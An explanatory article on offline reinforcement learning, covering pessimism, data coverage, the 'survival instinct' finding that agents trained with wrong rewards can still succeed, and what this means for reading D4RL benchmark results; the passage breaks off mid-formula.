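# Can biased data coverage stand in for a correct reward? Offline reinforcement learning and how to read its benchmarks

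## Learning from a fixed dataset: rewards, coverage and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction during training. Each recorded step has a reward, a number that rates how good the step was, and the agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) flipped the sign of every reward in recordings of a simulated one-legged robot, so that hopping forward counted as bad, and trained agents on the altered data. The agents still learned to hop forward, often better than the policy that had produced the recordings.

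In most reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts. This trial and error is unacceptable in some settings. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of treatments and their outcomes. Offline RL trains an agent on such records alone, ideally so that it does better than the people or programs whose decisions were recorded.

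### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

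A robot starts in square 1 of a four-square corridor, with a charger in square 4. In squares 1 to 3, it can roll forward or turn through a side door into a stairwell. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, leaving by a door earns 0, and either one ends the run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "always roll forward". The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it. With γ = 0.9, rolling forward three times gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which is the highest possible.

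The dataset is a collection of transitions, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced them, which may be one policy, a person, or a mixture of several. Suppose an operator drove the robot in the corridor and never used a door.

The true reward is the one used to judge the finished agent, and the data reward is the label attached to each recorded transition. Normally they are the same. In experiments with wrong rewards, researchers replace the labels with zeros, random numbers, a constant or the negated true reward, but still score the finished agent on the true reward.

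### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They fit it with the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. In the corridor, rolling forward has a value of 0.9 from square 2 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from square 1.

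The dataset has no example of the door in square 2, but a neural network returns a number for every input. Suppose it returns 1.5 for the door, more than any route in the corridor can earn. An algorithm that looks for the best next action picks the door, and the estimate for rolling forward from square 1 becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 instead of 0.81. The error has now spread to an action that the data do contain. An underestimate would have changed nothing, because the algorithm uses only the highest estimate, so maximization favors overestimates. An agent with access to the corridor would try the door, earn nothing and correct the estimate. Levine and colleagues explain that this correction never happens offline, and the errors accumulate over the rounds of training.

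Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how serious this is in practice. They trained a standard algorithm on three datasets recorded from the simulated hopper, with no access to the simulator. The first held a million varied steps from an agent's entire training run. The second was the growing memory of an agent still in training, so both agents learned from the same data. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. In every case the offline learner performed much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Even with expert data, it soon drifted towards actions the expert never took. More data does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which performance rose and then collapsed, whatever the size of the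 dataset.

### Forms of pessimism

Pessimism is the standard remedy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the practice in online learning, where algorithms inflate the value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them. An offline agent cannot try them, so its algorithm deflates their value instead.

A choice between slot machines shows why pessimism helps. Suppose one machine has paid 0.7 on average over a thousand plays and another has paid 1.0 on average over two. Ranking by averages favours the second machine on almost no evidence. A pessimistic rule instead ranks the machines by the lower end of a confidence interval. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) derives the guarantee for this rule in a few lines. The chosen machine's true average is at least as high as its own lower bound, which is at least as high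 as the best machine's lower bound. The loss is therefore no larger than the gap between the best machine's true average and its lower bound. Poor knowledge of the other machines does not increase this limit.

Algorithms for longer tasks apply the idea in several ways. The most direct is to stay near the recorded actions. In Fujimoto and colleagues' method, a generative model produces actions resembling those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes whichever of the results has the highest estimated value. Other methods penalise distance from the behaviour policy, and their effect depends on how distance is measured. Levine and colleagues point out that if the recorded operator acted at random, penalising differences in how often each action is taken forces the agent to act almost at random too. Limiting which actions are allowed still leaves the agent free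 to take the best recorded action every time.

Count-based penalties work on the values instead. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), due to Jin, Yang and Wang, changes the Bellman update to

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a),

where the penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about that state and action. Li and colleagues use a version for small problems in which Γ is proportional to 1/√n, with n the number of times the pair occurs in the data, so four times as many recordings halve the penalty.

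Penalties at every step can add up, making an algorithm so cautious that it misses good policies. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) therefore compute a lower bound only for the start of the task. They consider all value functions that agree with the data and judge each policy by the lowest starting value among them. Model-based methods instead fit a simulator to the data and train the agent inside it. MOPO, for instance, lowers the reward wherever the simulator is unreliable, so that the agent gains nothing by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

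Li and colleagues tested five algorithms with wrong rewards:

- ATAC, from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a game in which a critic picks, among value functions that fit the data, one that makes the policy look bad relative to the behaviour policy, and an actor improves the policy against that critic.
- PSPI, from Xie and colleagues, repeatedly finds the most unfavourable value function that fits the data for the current policy, then shifts probability towards the actions that still score well under it.
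- CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a training term that pushes down the values of actions absent from the data.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values from recorded actions alone, then imitates those actions with more weight on the better ones.
- The decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a target return, without explicitly maximizing anything.

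ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. IQL has no explicit pessimism, though its reliance on recorded actions can have a similar effect.

### Coverage

Data coverage, or support, is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the data distribution. Because coverage concerns single steps, the data can cover every step of a trip that no recording shows in full. This happens, for example, when some corridor recordings stop at square 3 and others begin there. An algorithm can join the pieces, which researchers call stitching.

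Analyses of offline learning commonly assume single-policy concentrability, which means that the data include everything the optimal policy would visit. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ(s, a) the share of the data that falls on it. The ratio d/μ must be at most some finite number C for every pair. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, C is at least 10. In Jiang and Xie's bound, the learned policy's shortfall relative to the optimal policy grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of recorded transitions, so when C is ten times larger, the same bound requires ten times as much data.

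Without pessimism, the same kind of bound requires good coverage of every policy the algorithm might consider. In some tasks, no dataset can provide this. For example, in a task that branches in two at each of 20 steps, Jiang and Xie's argument puts the corresponding C above a million for any dataset. Pessimism removes this requirement and also gives a guarantee relative to any well-covered policy when the data don't cover the optimal one.

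All these guarantees suppose that the data reward is the true reward. They give no reason to expect a good policy from negated labels.

### Behaviour cloning and the D4RL benchmark

A simpler way to use recordings is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state and ignores rewards. Its weakness is that small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, where the network makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues give a bound on the number of mistakes in a run of H steps that grows as H²ε, where ε is the error rate on familiar states. The bound grows only as Hε if an expert can also label the states that the learner itself reaches. With 1,000 steps and one error per thousand, the two bounds are about 1,000 mistakes and about one. BC is the natural baseline for offline RL because an algorithm that uses rewards should beat one that discards them, at least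 when the recorded behaviour is mediocre.

The best-known benchmark for this comparison is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks and datasets assembled because earlier tests did not separate new algorithms from simple baselines. It covers mazes, robot hands, kitchen tasks and driving, but the three locomotion tasks matter most here. They are hopper (one leg), walker2d (two legs) and halfcheetah (a running two-legged body). Researchers train agents on the recorded data and then score them in the simulator. The datasets are still available, and the dataset library *Minari* (2026) lists 31 in its D4RL collection. The locomotion dataset types are as follows.

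| Dataset | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial settings |
| medium | One million steps from a policy whose training stopped early |
| medium-replay | Everything the agent experienced on its way to the medium level (about 200,000 steps for hopper) |
| medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker behaviour, two million steps in all |
| expert | A near-optimal policy |

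Because raw returns differ between tasks, Fu and colleagues introduced a normalized score:

100 × (agent's return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, but an agent can score below 0 or above 100. In their first tests, offline algorithms roughly matched the behaviour policy on expert data and beat it on weaker data. The rewards seemed a natural explanation for the improvement.

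### From a curiosity to an explanation

An agent that gathers its own experience usually learns the wrong behavior from a wrong reward. Negating the reward in the corridor makes reaching the charger worth −1. An exploring robot soon tries a door, finds that leaving is worth 0, and leaves every time. A pessimistic agent trained on the operator's recordings with the same negated rewards still goes to the charger. The recordings contain no exits through doors, so the algorithm values leaving below −1.

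In this corridor, staying inside the data means copying the operator, and copying was the first explanation offered for why offline RL can succeed with wrong rewards. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) wanted to test rewards learned from human preferences, so they first checked which D4RL tasks needed a reward at all. They replaced every reward label with zero or with the dataset's average reward, and on many tasks performance hardly suffered. They attributed the result on expert data to the similarity between offline RL and behaviour cloning. One algorithm they used, advantage-weighted regression, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that are better than average. When all rewards are zero, the weights are equal and the algorithm is exactly behaviour cloning. On random or multi-task data, however, the same replacements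 hurt performance substantially. The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), concluded that a high score on many of these tasks is poor evidence of a well-learned reward.

Copying cannot explain the hopper results, because the recordings include many falls and agents trained with wrong rewards outperformed both the policy that generated the data and clones of it. Li and colleagues, who did not know of the earlier work when they submitted their paper, provided the explanation it lacked. Pessimism makes agents tend to stay within their data over the long run, which they call the survival instinct. In many datasets, the policies that do this also perform the task well.

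## How pessimism keeps an agent inside its data

Li and colleagues illustrate the survival instinct with a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains walls, lava and a key. At each step it goes forward, turns left or turns right. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there with no further penalty. The best route reaches the key on the ninth move, for a return of 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92.

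The dataset has 500 episodes. The agent follows the best route in 100 of them and follows the same route into the lava in the other 400. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, whereas the successful episodes run for all 20 steps.

A behaviour-cloning agent takes the most frequent recorded action in each state. Where the two routes split, four out of five episodes go towards the lava, so the clone does too. It scores −1.19, which is −1 for the lava and −0.19 for nineteen other moves. PEVI, the count-based algorithm from the previous section, scores 0.92 from the same 500 episodes, whether the reward labels are the true reward, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated reward.

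### Pessimistic value iteration step by step

Jin, Yang and Wang proved in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) that, for one standard class of tasks, no algorithm can guarantee substantially better results than PEVI in the worst case. The version for the grid keeps a separate value for each state at each of the 20 steps. It fills them in from the last step to the first:

1. It sets the value of every state after step 20 to 0.
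2. For each state and action at step h, it counts the episodes that took that action in that state at that step. Call this count n.
3. If n is at least 1, it adds the recorded reward to the value of the next state, averages the sum over those episodes, and subtracts β/√n. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. It raises any result below a set floor to the floor, and lowers any result above a set ceiling to the ceiling.
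5. If n is 0, it gives the action the floor value.
6. It picks the action with the highest value, which becomes the value of the state.

The floor does most of the work in this example. Li and colleagues, who turned it into an adjustable setting, use

floor at step h = lowest possible return − β × (number of steps left) − 1.

The lowest possible return is 0 for zero and random labels. For negated labels it is −1, because only the key has a negative label in that case. With β = 0, the floor is therefore −1 for zero and random labels and −2 for negated labels.

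### The two recorded routes under wrong rewards

In the first case, with zero labels and β = 0, the route to the key collects 0 at every step and runs to the end of the episode, so it is worth 0. The route to the lava also collects 0 at every step, but its recording stops in the lava. No episode contains an action there, so every action gets the floor value and the lava square is worth −1. Because each state's value includes the value of the next state, this −1 passes back one step at a time to the point where the routes split. There the algorithm chooses the route to the key because 0 is higher than −1.

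Negated labels are a harder test because they give a reward of 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. The route to the key has rewards of 0.01 on each of eight moves and then −1, for a total of −0.92. Suppose a route to the lava has five ordinary moves before the one that touches it. Its rewards add up to 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, and it arrives in a square worth −2, for a total of −0.95, so the key route scores higher by 0.03. In general, the lava route is worth −1 plus 0.01 for each ordinary move before the lava, so the key route scores higher only if there are fewer than eight such moves.

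The same calculation for all four sets of labels, again with five ordinary moves before the lava, gives these values:

| Labels | Route to the key | Route to the lava |
|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.92 | −16.05 |
| zero | 0 | −1 |
| random, 0 to 1 | about 10 | about 2 |
| negated | −0.92 | −0.95 |

Random reward labels are weak evidence for the survival instinct here. They average 0.5 per step, so a 20-step episode collects about 10 and a 6-step episode about 3, and even an algorithm with no pessimism would prefer the longer one. This is true of any task in which failure ends the episode early. Labels of zero don't favor longer episodes, and negated labels favor moving towards the lava.

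Under negated labels, the result depends on how the algorithm values the end of a recording. If it gave the lava square a value of 0, the lava route would be worth 1.05 and the agent would walk into the lava. The square would get that value if the last step were stored as a terminal transition, a step marked as ending the episode, because standard updates give a finished episode no future value. With five ordinary moves before the lava, the agent chooses the key only if the square is worth less than −1.97, so the floor of −2 is barely low enough.

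A stronger penalty, such as β = 0.1, widens the margin. Each step on the key route appears in at least 100 episodes, so it loses at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01, and the whole route loses at most 0.2. Its value is therefore at least −1.12. On the other route, the agent reaches the lava with 14 steps left, where the floor is −1 − 1.4 − 1 = −3.4, so that route's value is at most 1.05 − 3.4 = −2.35. The gap grows from 0.03 to more than 1.2 because the penalty on recorded steps shrinks as the number of recordings grows, while the floor falls by the full β for every missing step.

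Theoretical work uses a far larger β. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyses a count-based version with a penalty of order H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This would make β about 20 in the grid, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues point out that the grid does not need this guard against small samples, because taking a given action in a given state always has the same result.

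The labels still determine the values, even where they do not change the route. With negated labels, PEVI values its route at −0.92 when the true return is 0.92. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learned a reward from human preferences, relabelled D4RL datasets with it and trained policies that did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The paper argues that a well-engineered reward is essential for the value function to match the actual future reward. The grid results support that claim about values, but they also show that an agent can choose the right route with badly wrong values.

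### The constrained problem behind the behaviour

Li and colleagues prove that the grid is an instance of a general pattern. Define the out-of-coverage cost of a state-action pair as

c(s, a) = 1 if the pair has zero probability under the data distribution, and 0 otherwise.

Write V_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of a reward r when the agent follows policy π, and V_c(π) for the same sum of the cost c. A policy that never leaves the coverage has V_c(π) = 0. If r̃ is the data reward, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

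maximize V_r̃(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) = 0.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The constraint comes from the low values that pessimism gives to everything outside the data, and isn't written in the algorithm's code.

In the corridor from the previous section, the operator never used a door, so each door has a cost of 1. Rolling forward to the charger is the only policy that meets the constraint, so the reward labels don't affect the choice. In the grid, only the key route stays inside the recordings for 20 steps. The lava route leaves them at its seventh step, when the agent must act in a square where no episode has an action. If several policies meet the constraint, the agent chooses among them using the reward in the data, and a wrong reward can lead to a bad choice. Li, Misra and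 colleagues observe in *Survival Instinct in Offline RL* that the survival instinct can override the pursuit of reward altogether, as in one hopper dataset where policies trained with different labels look much the same.

At least one policy must be able to meet the constraint. Single-policy concentrability assumes that the data include everything the optimal policy would visit. Under this assumption, the optimal policy has zero cost and so meets the constraint.

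### Admissibility

The labels in a dataset fix the reward only for recorded state-action pairs. Many reward functions agree with them there and differ elsewhere. For a number R, consider all reward functions that equal the data reward on the coverage and take any values between −R and 1 outside it. An algorithm is R-admissible if, with high probability, the policy it learns does well under every one of these functions at once. In symbols, if π̂ is the learned policy, then for every such reward function r̄ and every policy π,

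V_r̄(π) − V_r̄(π̂) ≤ error(π),

where the error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided the data cover π.

With R = 10, one of these functions gives a reward of −10 for every door in the corridor. Under that function, an agent that often used doors would do far worse than one that rolled forward, an action the data cover. An admissible algorithm must therefore avoid the doors, whatever their true reward. A larger R makes the condition stricter, so R measures how pessimistic the algorithm is.

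Covering so many reward functions at once doesn't require much more data, because all the functions agree on the recorded pairs and a single statistical analysis of those pairs applies to all of them. Outside the data, the proofs use only the range of possible values.

### The proof

The proof shows that the learned policy π̂ earns nearly as much data reward as π†, the best policy for the constrained problem, and rarely leaves the data's coverage. The proof uses a penalty for leaving that is not part of the algorithm.

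First, suppose policies may have an out-of-coverage cost of up to some small δ. Let κ(δ) be the most data reward that any of them can gain over π† as a result. A standard result on constrained optimization gives a fine λ per unit of cost, no larger than κ(δ)/δ, at which breaking the constraint hardly pays. For every policy π,

V_r̃(π) − λV_c(π) ≤ V_r̃(π†) + κ(δ).

Next, raise the fine by 1 and build it into the reward:

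r†(s, a) = r̃(s, a) − (λ + 1) c(s, a).

This penalized reward equals the data reward on the coverage. Since data rewards lie between −1 and 1, it is never below −(λ + 2) outside the coverage. If K is an upper bound on κ(δ), then λ is at most K/δ. The penalized reward is therefore one of the functions that an admissible algorithm must handle when R = K/δ + 2.

Admissibility now guarantees that π̂ does nearly as well as π† under the penalized reward. Write e for the remaining error. Because π† never leaves the coverage and pays no fine,

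V_r†(π̂) ≥ V_r̃(π†) − e.

The result for the data reward follows because the penalty can only lower a policy's total reward. Therefore, V_r̃(π̂) is at least V_r†(π̂), and hence at least V_r̃(π†) − e.

The extra 1 in the fine limits how often π̂ leaves. At fine λ, no policy can end up more than κ(δ) ahead of π†. At fine λ + 1, a policy with cost V_c(π̂) loses a further V_c(π̂), so

V_r†(π̂) ≤ V_r̃(π†) + κ(δ) − V_c(π̂).

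The last two inequalities together give V_c(π̂) ≤ κ(δ) + e. Li and colleagues give a slightly looser bound, δ + κ(δ) + e. They assume that κ(δ) goes to zero with δ, so choosing a small δ makes V_c(π̂) small. A smaller δ requires a larger R, which makes the algorithm more pessimistic.

Limiting the expected cost also limits the chance that a run leaves the coverage. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, every run that leaves has a cost of at least 1, so if the expected cost is 0.02, at most 2% of runs leave.

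For such tasks Li and colleagues also give a specific fine, 2H + 1, where H is the number of steps, so it would be 41 in the 20-step grid. The total data reward lies between −H and H, so leaving the data can gain at most 2H, which is less than the fine. The argument assumes that any policy that ever leaves has an expected cost of at least 1, which is true when each action always has the same result but not when chance is involved. Suppose a recorded action leads to a state with no recorded continuation one time in a hundred. Its expected cost is 0.01, so the expected fine is only 0.01 × 41 = 0.41, and a reward of 1 is enough to make the risk worthwhile. A larger fine would deter the agent, and the general theorem allows for one.

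So far the proof concerns only the data reward and coverage. For the agent to do well on the true reward, the dataset also needs positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay inside the dataset and do well on the data reward also do the task well.

### Why copying recorded actions is not enough

The behaviour-cloning agent in the grid takes only recorded actions until it reaches the lava. Each action looks safe by itself, but together they lead to a square where the data end. To avoid that square, an agent has to look ahead. PEVI does this by passing the lava square's low value back to the fork, six moves before the data end.

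Cloning keeps an agent inside the data only under a stronger condition. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dataset whose distribution matches the states and actions that one policy, or a mixture of policies, would visit in full runs. Recordings that were cut short do not match, because the policy would have kept acting after the recording stopped. If an engineer halts a robot just before a collision, the data contain neither the crash that the robot's policy was about to cause nor anything that would have followed it.

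The hopper recordings have a similar gap. The policy that produced them falls over, but each episode ends when the robot is about to fall, so the data contain only upright states. A policy cloned from these data repeats the actions that led to the fall, while a pessimistic agent avoids them if its algorithm assigns a low value to the point where the recording ends.

The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart when all the recordings come from experts, as Shin and colleagues suspected. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) therefore includes agents trained with zero rewards as a reference for judging learned rewards. The two kinds can be told apart on the grid because most of its recordings are bad.

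### Algorithms covered by the proof

Li and colleagues list nine algorithms as admissible. The table shows where each algorithm's pessimism comes from and how fast its error shrinks as the number of recorded transitions, N, grows.

| Algorithm | Source of pessimism | Error shrinks as |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | A critic chooses values that fit the data and make the policy look bad relative to the recorded behaviour | N^(−1/3) |
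| PSPI | A critic chooses values that fit the data and make the policy's starting value low | N^(−1/3) |
| VI-LCB | A count-based penalty lowers values, much as in PEVI | N^(−1/2) |
| PPI and PQI | The algorithm ignores actions whose share of the data is below a threshold | N^(−1/4) |
| ARMOR | The least favourable simulator that fits the data judges the policy against a reference policy | N^(−1/2) |
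| CPPO | The least favourable simulator that fits the data judges the policy's total return | N^(−1/2) |
| MOReL | The agent receives a fixed low reward wherever simulators that fit the data disagree | N^(−1/4) |
| MOPO | A penalty lowers the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain | no rate given |

Halving the error takes four times as much data at the fastest of these rates and sixteen times as much at the slowest. Li and colleagues did not try to find the best possible rates, so the table is not a ranking.

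The evidence for some entries is weaker than for others. Li and colleagues sketch the argument for MOPO but omit the proof. Several proofs apply to modified versions of the algorithms. For example, the original CPPO, MOReL and MOPO require a known reward function, while the modified versions learn it from the labels.

The proof for ATAC is more seriously restricted because it assumes that the data distribution is an average of what policies would visit in full runs. Under that condition, cloning would also stay inside the data. The proof therefore does not cover recordings cut short, where the survival instinct matters most. The theorem plausibly explains the striking hopper results, which ATAC produced, but does not imply them. The proof for PSPI, which also did well with wrong rewards, does not need this assumption.

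CQL, IQL and the decision transformer are not on the list, but Li and colleagues say the list is incomplete, so these algorithms may still have a survival instinct. The paper compares IQL to PPI and PQI, which explicitly exclude poorly supported actions. The decision transformer has no pessimism to adjust, so any tendency it has to stay inside the data must come from its training to predict recorded actions.

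### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee becomes informative only for very large datasets. For a problem the size of the grid (about 300 state-action pairs), with a discount factor of 0.99 and a concentrability constant C of 10, the bound for VI-LCB falls to a tenth of the largest possible value only after about 300 billion transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The D4RL locomotion datasets have at most about two million. Real errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound cannot explain why a dataset of ordinary size is enough.

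The required pessimism is also extreme in the worst case. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −100 to 100, so K can be as high as 200. For δ = 0.1, the theorem then requires R = 2,002. In their experiments, Li and colleagues let the values in ATAC and PSPI fall to about twice the worst possible return, which by their result guarantees only R = 2. That is less than K/δ + 2 whenever the agent could gain anything by leaving the data's coverage. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a modest floor can be enough, as the grid shows. Whether a practical algorithm is pessimistic enough still has to be tested by experiment.

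As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis also leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds one. PEVI solves the grid exactly by filling in a table, but a neural network learns approximate values from samples, and in a locomotion episode it may have to propagate the low value of leaving the data back through hundreds of steps.

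Coverage is the hardest part to carry over. All the proofs of admissibility are for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where a state-action pair is either in the data distribution or not. A robot's joint angles are continuous, so an agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice. If the behaviour policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, as many policies in robotics do, every action has positive probability density. Strictly speaking, the support then includes every action in the states the policy visits, so the constraint rules out almost nothing. A graded version of coverage, which treats rare actions as suspect as well as absent ones, must be what keeps a practical agent near its data. The count penalty in PEVI works this way. A neural network has to estimate rarity from how similar a new state is to recorded ones, which the theorem does not address.

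Ni, Derman and Jain (2025) drop pessimism altogether in *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*. They keep a range of plausible models of the world and train an agent to maximize its expected reward across them, adapting as it learns which model fits. They report that in a slot-machine problem this approach excels on low-quality datasets. Such an agent values an unrecorded action by its average over plausible worlds instead of its worst case, so the proof of a survival instinct doesn't apply to it. Training it on the hopper recordings with negated rewards would directly test whether pessimism is what keeps an agent inside its data. If it still hopped forward, something other than pessimism would have to be responsible.

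## How a dataset can carry the task

Staying inside the data helps an agent only if the behaviour there is good. If the corridor operator had always left by the door in square 2, a pessimistic agent would leave by that door too, even with correct reward labels. Li and colleagues' formal definition of positive data bias excludes such datasets.

### Positive data bias

The definition builds on the constrained problem from the previous section, in which an agent maximizes the data reward without leaving the coverage. A policy solves that problem to within δ if it earns at most δ less data reward than the best policy that stays inside, and its out-of-coverage cost is at most δ. Write r for the true reward, π* for the optimal policy and R̃ for a class of data rewards, such as all rewards between −1 and 1. The data distribution is 1/ε-positively biased with respect to R̃ if

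V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

for every data reward in R̃, every δ ≥ 0 and every policy π that solves the resulting problem to within δ. The term O(δ) is at most proportional to δ.

ε is the true return an agent loses in the worst case, when it maximizes the most misleading reward in the class while staying inside the data and settles on the worst policy that does so. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when ε = 0.

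The same dataset can have a strong bias for one class of rewards and a weak one for another. Suppose the corridor data contain both the route to the charger and an exit through the door in square 2, and both count as proper ways to end a run. If the class contains only the true reward, ε is 0, because the best covered policy is the optimal one. Adding the zero reward to the class raises ε to 0.81, because both routes look equally good to an agent trained on the zero reward, and the exit earns nothing under the true reward. If the data contain no exits, ε is 0 for every reward.

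Because the bias is defined in terms of the true reward, nobody can confirm it from unlabelled recordings without knowing or assuming what good behaviour looks like.

### Labels that rank covered policies correctly

Li and colleagues prove that any of three conditions is enough for positive bias, as long as the data cover an optimal policy. One of them concerns the labels and includes potential-based shaping, an established way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number h(s), its potential, and uses the reward

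r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected potential of the next state) − h(s).

If squares 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor have potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the potential is 0 once the run is over, the shaped rewards for rolling forward are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.40. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.40 = 0.81, the same as before, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

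The labels may also be slightly wrong. If they differ from a shaped version of the true reward by at most ε₁ on covered state-action pairs, the loss is at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ). With ε₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2, compared with a largest possible return of 100.

Many labels can meet this condition because they have to match only on covered pairs. In the original corridor data, where the only recorded action is rolling forward, potentials of 1.62, 1.8 and 2 turn the true rewards of 0, 0 and 1 into 0, 0 and −1. The negated reward is therefore a shaped version of the true one on these recordings. The same potentials would make leaving by any door worth −1.62, compared with −0.81 for going to the charger. The data contain no labels for the doors, but pessimism gives them a low value. Potentials like these exist for any two rewards if the data contain just one action per state.

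### Data from an optimal policy

If the data contain exactly what an optimal policy would visit, ε is 0 for every reward between −1 and 1. Every action in the data is then one an optimal policy takes, so an agent can lose true return only by going outside the data. This confirms what Shin and colleagues suspected about expert data.

If a nearly optimal expert is deterministic, ε equals the expert's shortfall. Random choice among equally good actions does no harm. But if the expert occasionally takes a bad action, the dataset covers that action, and a wrong reward can make an agent take it every time.

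### Length bias

In many datasets, longer trajectories are closer to optimal, which Li and colleagues call length bias. In their formal version, any policy with an out-of-coverage cost of at most δ has a true return within (ε′ + O(δ))/(1 − γ) of the optimum, so bad policies soon leave the region the data covers.

One way to guarantee this is to record only steps whose true reward is within ε′ of the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, every recorded reward is at least 0.95, and γ is 0.99. An agent that stays within the data's coverage gets a return of at least 0.95/(1 − 0.99) = 95. No policy can get more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent loses at most 5 out of 100, whatever reward labels it was trained on. If it sometimes leaves the coverage, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to its out-of-coverage cost.

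The corridor fails this test because every reward before the charger is 0. It passes another, which asks that each recorded action be nearly as good as the best action in its state:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε′,

where V* and Q* are the values under optimal behaviour. The published proposition has the two terms the wrong way round, which would make the condition true of every dataset, but the proof uses the version given here.

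The grid meets neither of these conditions, although Li and colleagues cite it as an example of them. In 400 of its episodes, the agent steps into lava, which has a very low reward and is far worse than the best action. The grid does meet a separate condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. If every recorded episode that lasts all H steps earns within Hε′ of the optimum, then ε is Hε′. All of the grid's 20-step episodes earn the optimal 0.92, so ε is 0 even though four out of five episodes fail.

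The proof of this last result has a gap, because it treats every path inside the coverage as a recorded full-length episode, but an agent can stitch together pieces of different episodes. Suppose a robot wastes its first ten steps, and a supervisor halts it at a spot that a good run also reaches at step ten. The data then cover every step of a run that wastes ten steps and finishes well, although nobody recorded such a run. A wrong reward could lead the agent to choose that run. This can't happen if a single policy produced the data and the decision to stop depends only on the current state, as it does when a robot falls.

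### How recording practice creates the bias

Length bias can arise unintentionally when bad runs are cut short. The hopper simulator ends an episode when the body sinks too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. An engineer watching a real robot stops it before a collision. Li and colleagues add that researchers, who have limited time, commonly stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress.

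When episodes end only at a fixed time limit, good and bad runs are equally long. In the original Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps, so an arm that idles leaves as long a recording as one that opens the drawer. Li and colleagues say that Meta-World data in general have no positive bias.

The bias appears if the goal counts as a state where the agent can stay. The data then cover every later step of a successful run, but they stop when a failed run times out. For a task with exactly H steps, Li and colleagues suggest either adding a step that only the goal state can use or cutting every failed run one step short. In theory one missing step is enough, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids leaving the data, even late in a run. But the algorithm must not treat the time limit as a proper ending, or the failed runs will look complete.

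People can also create the bias afterwards by discarding bad runs. If someone deletes the 400 lava episodes from the grid dataset, even behaviour cloning reaches the key. That person has to judge each episode, and the judgement does the work of a reward with two values, keep and discard. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, makes the connection explicit. Removing trajectories with negative rewards and imitating the rest amounts to maximizing

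sum over kept trajectories τ of μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ),

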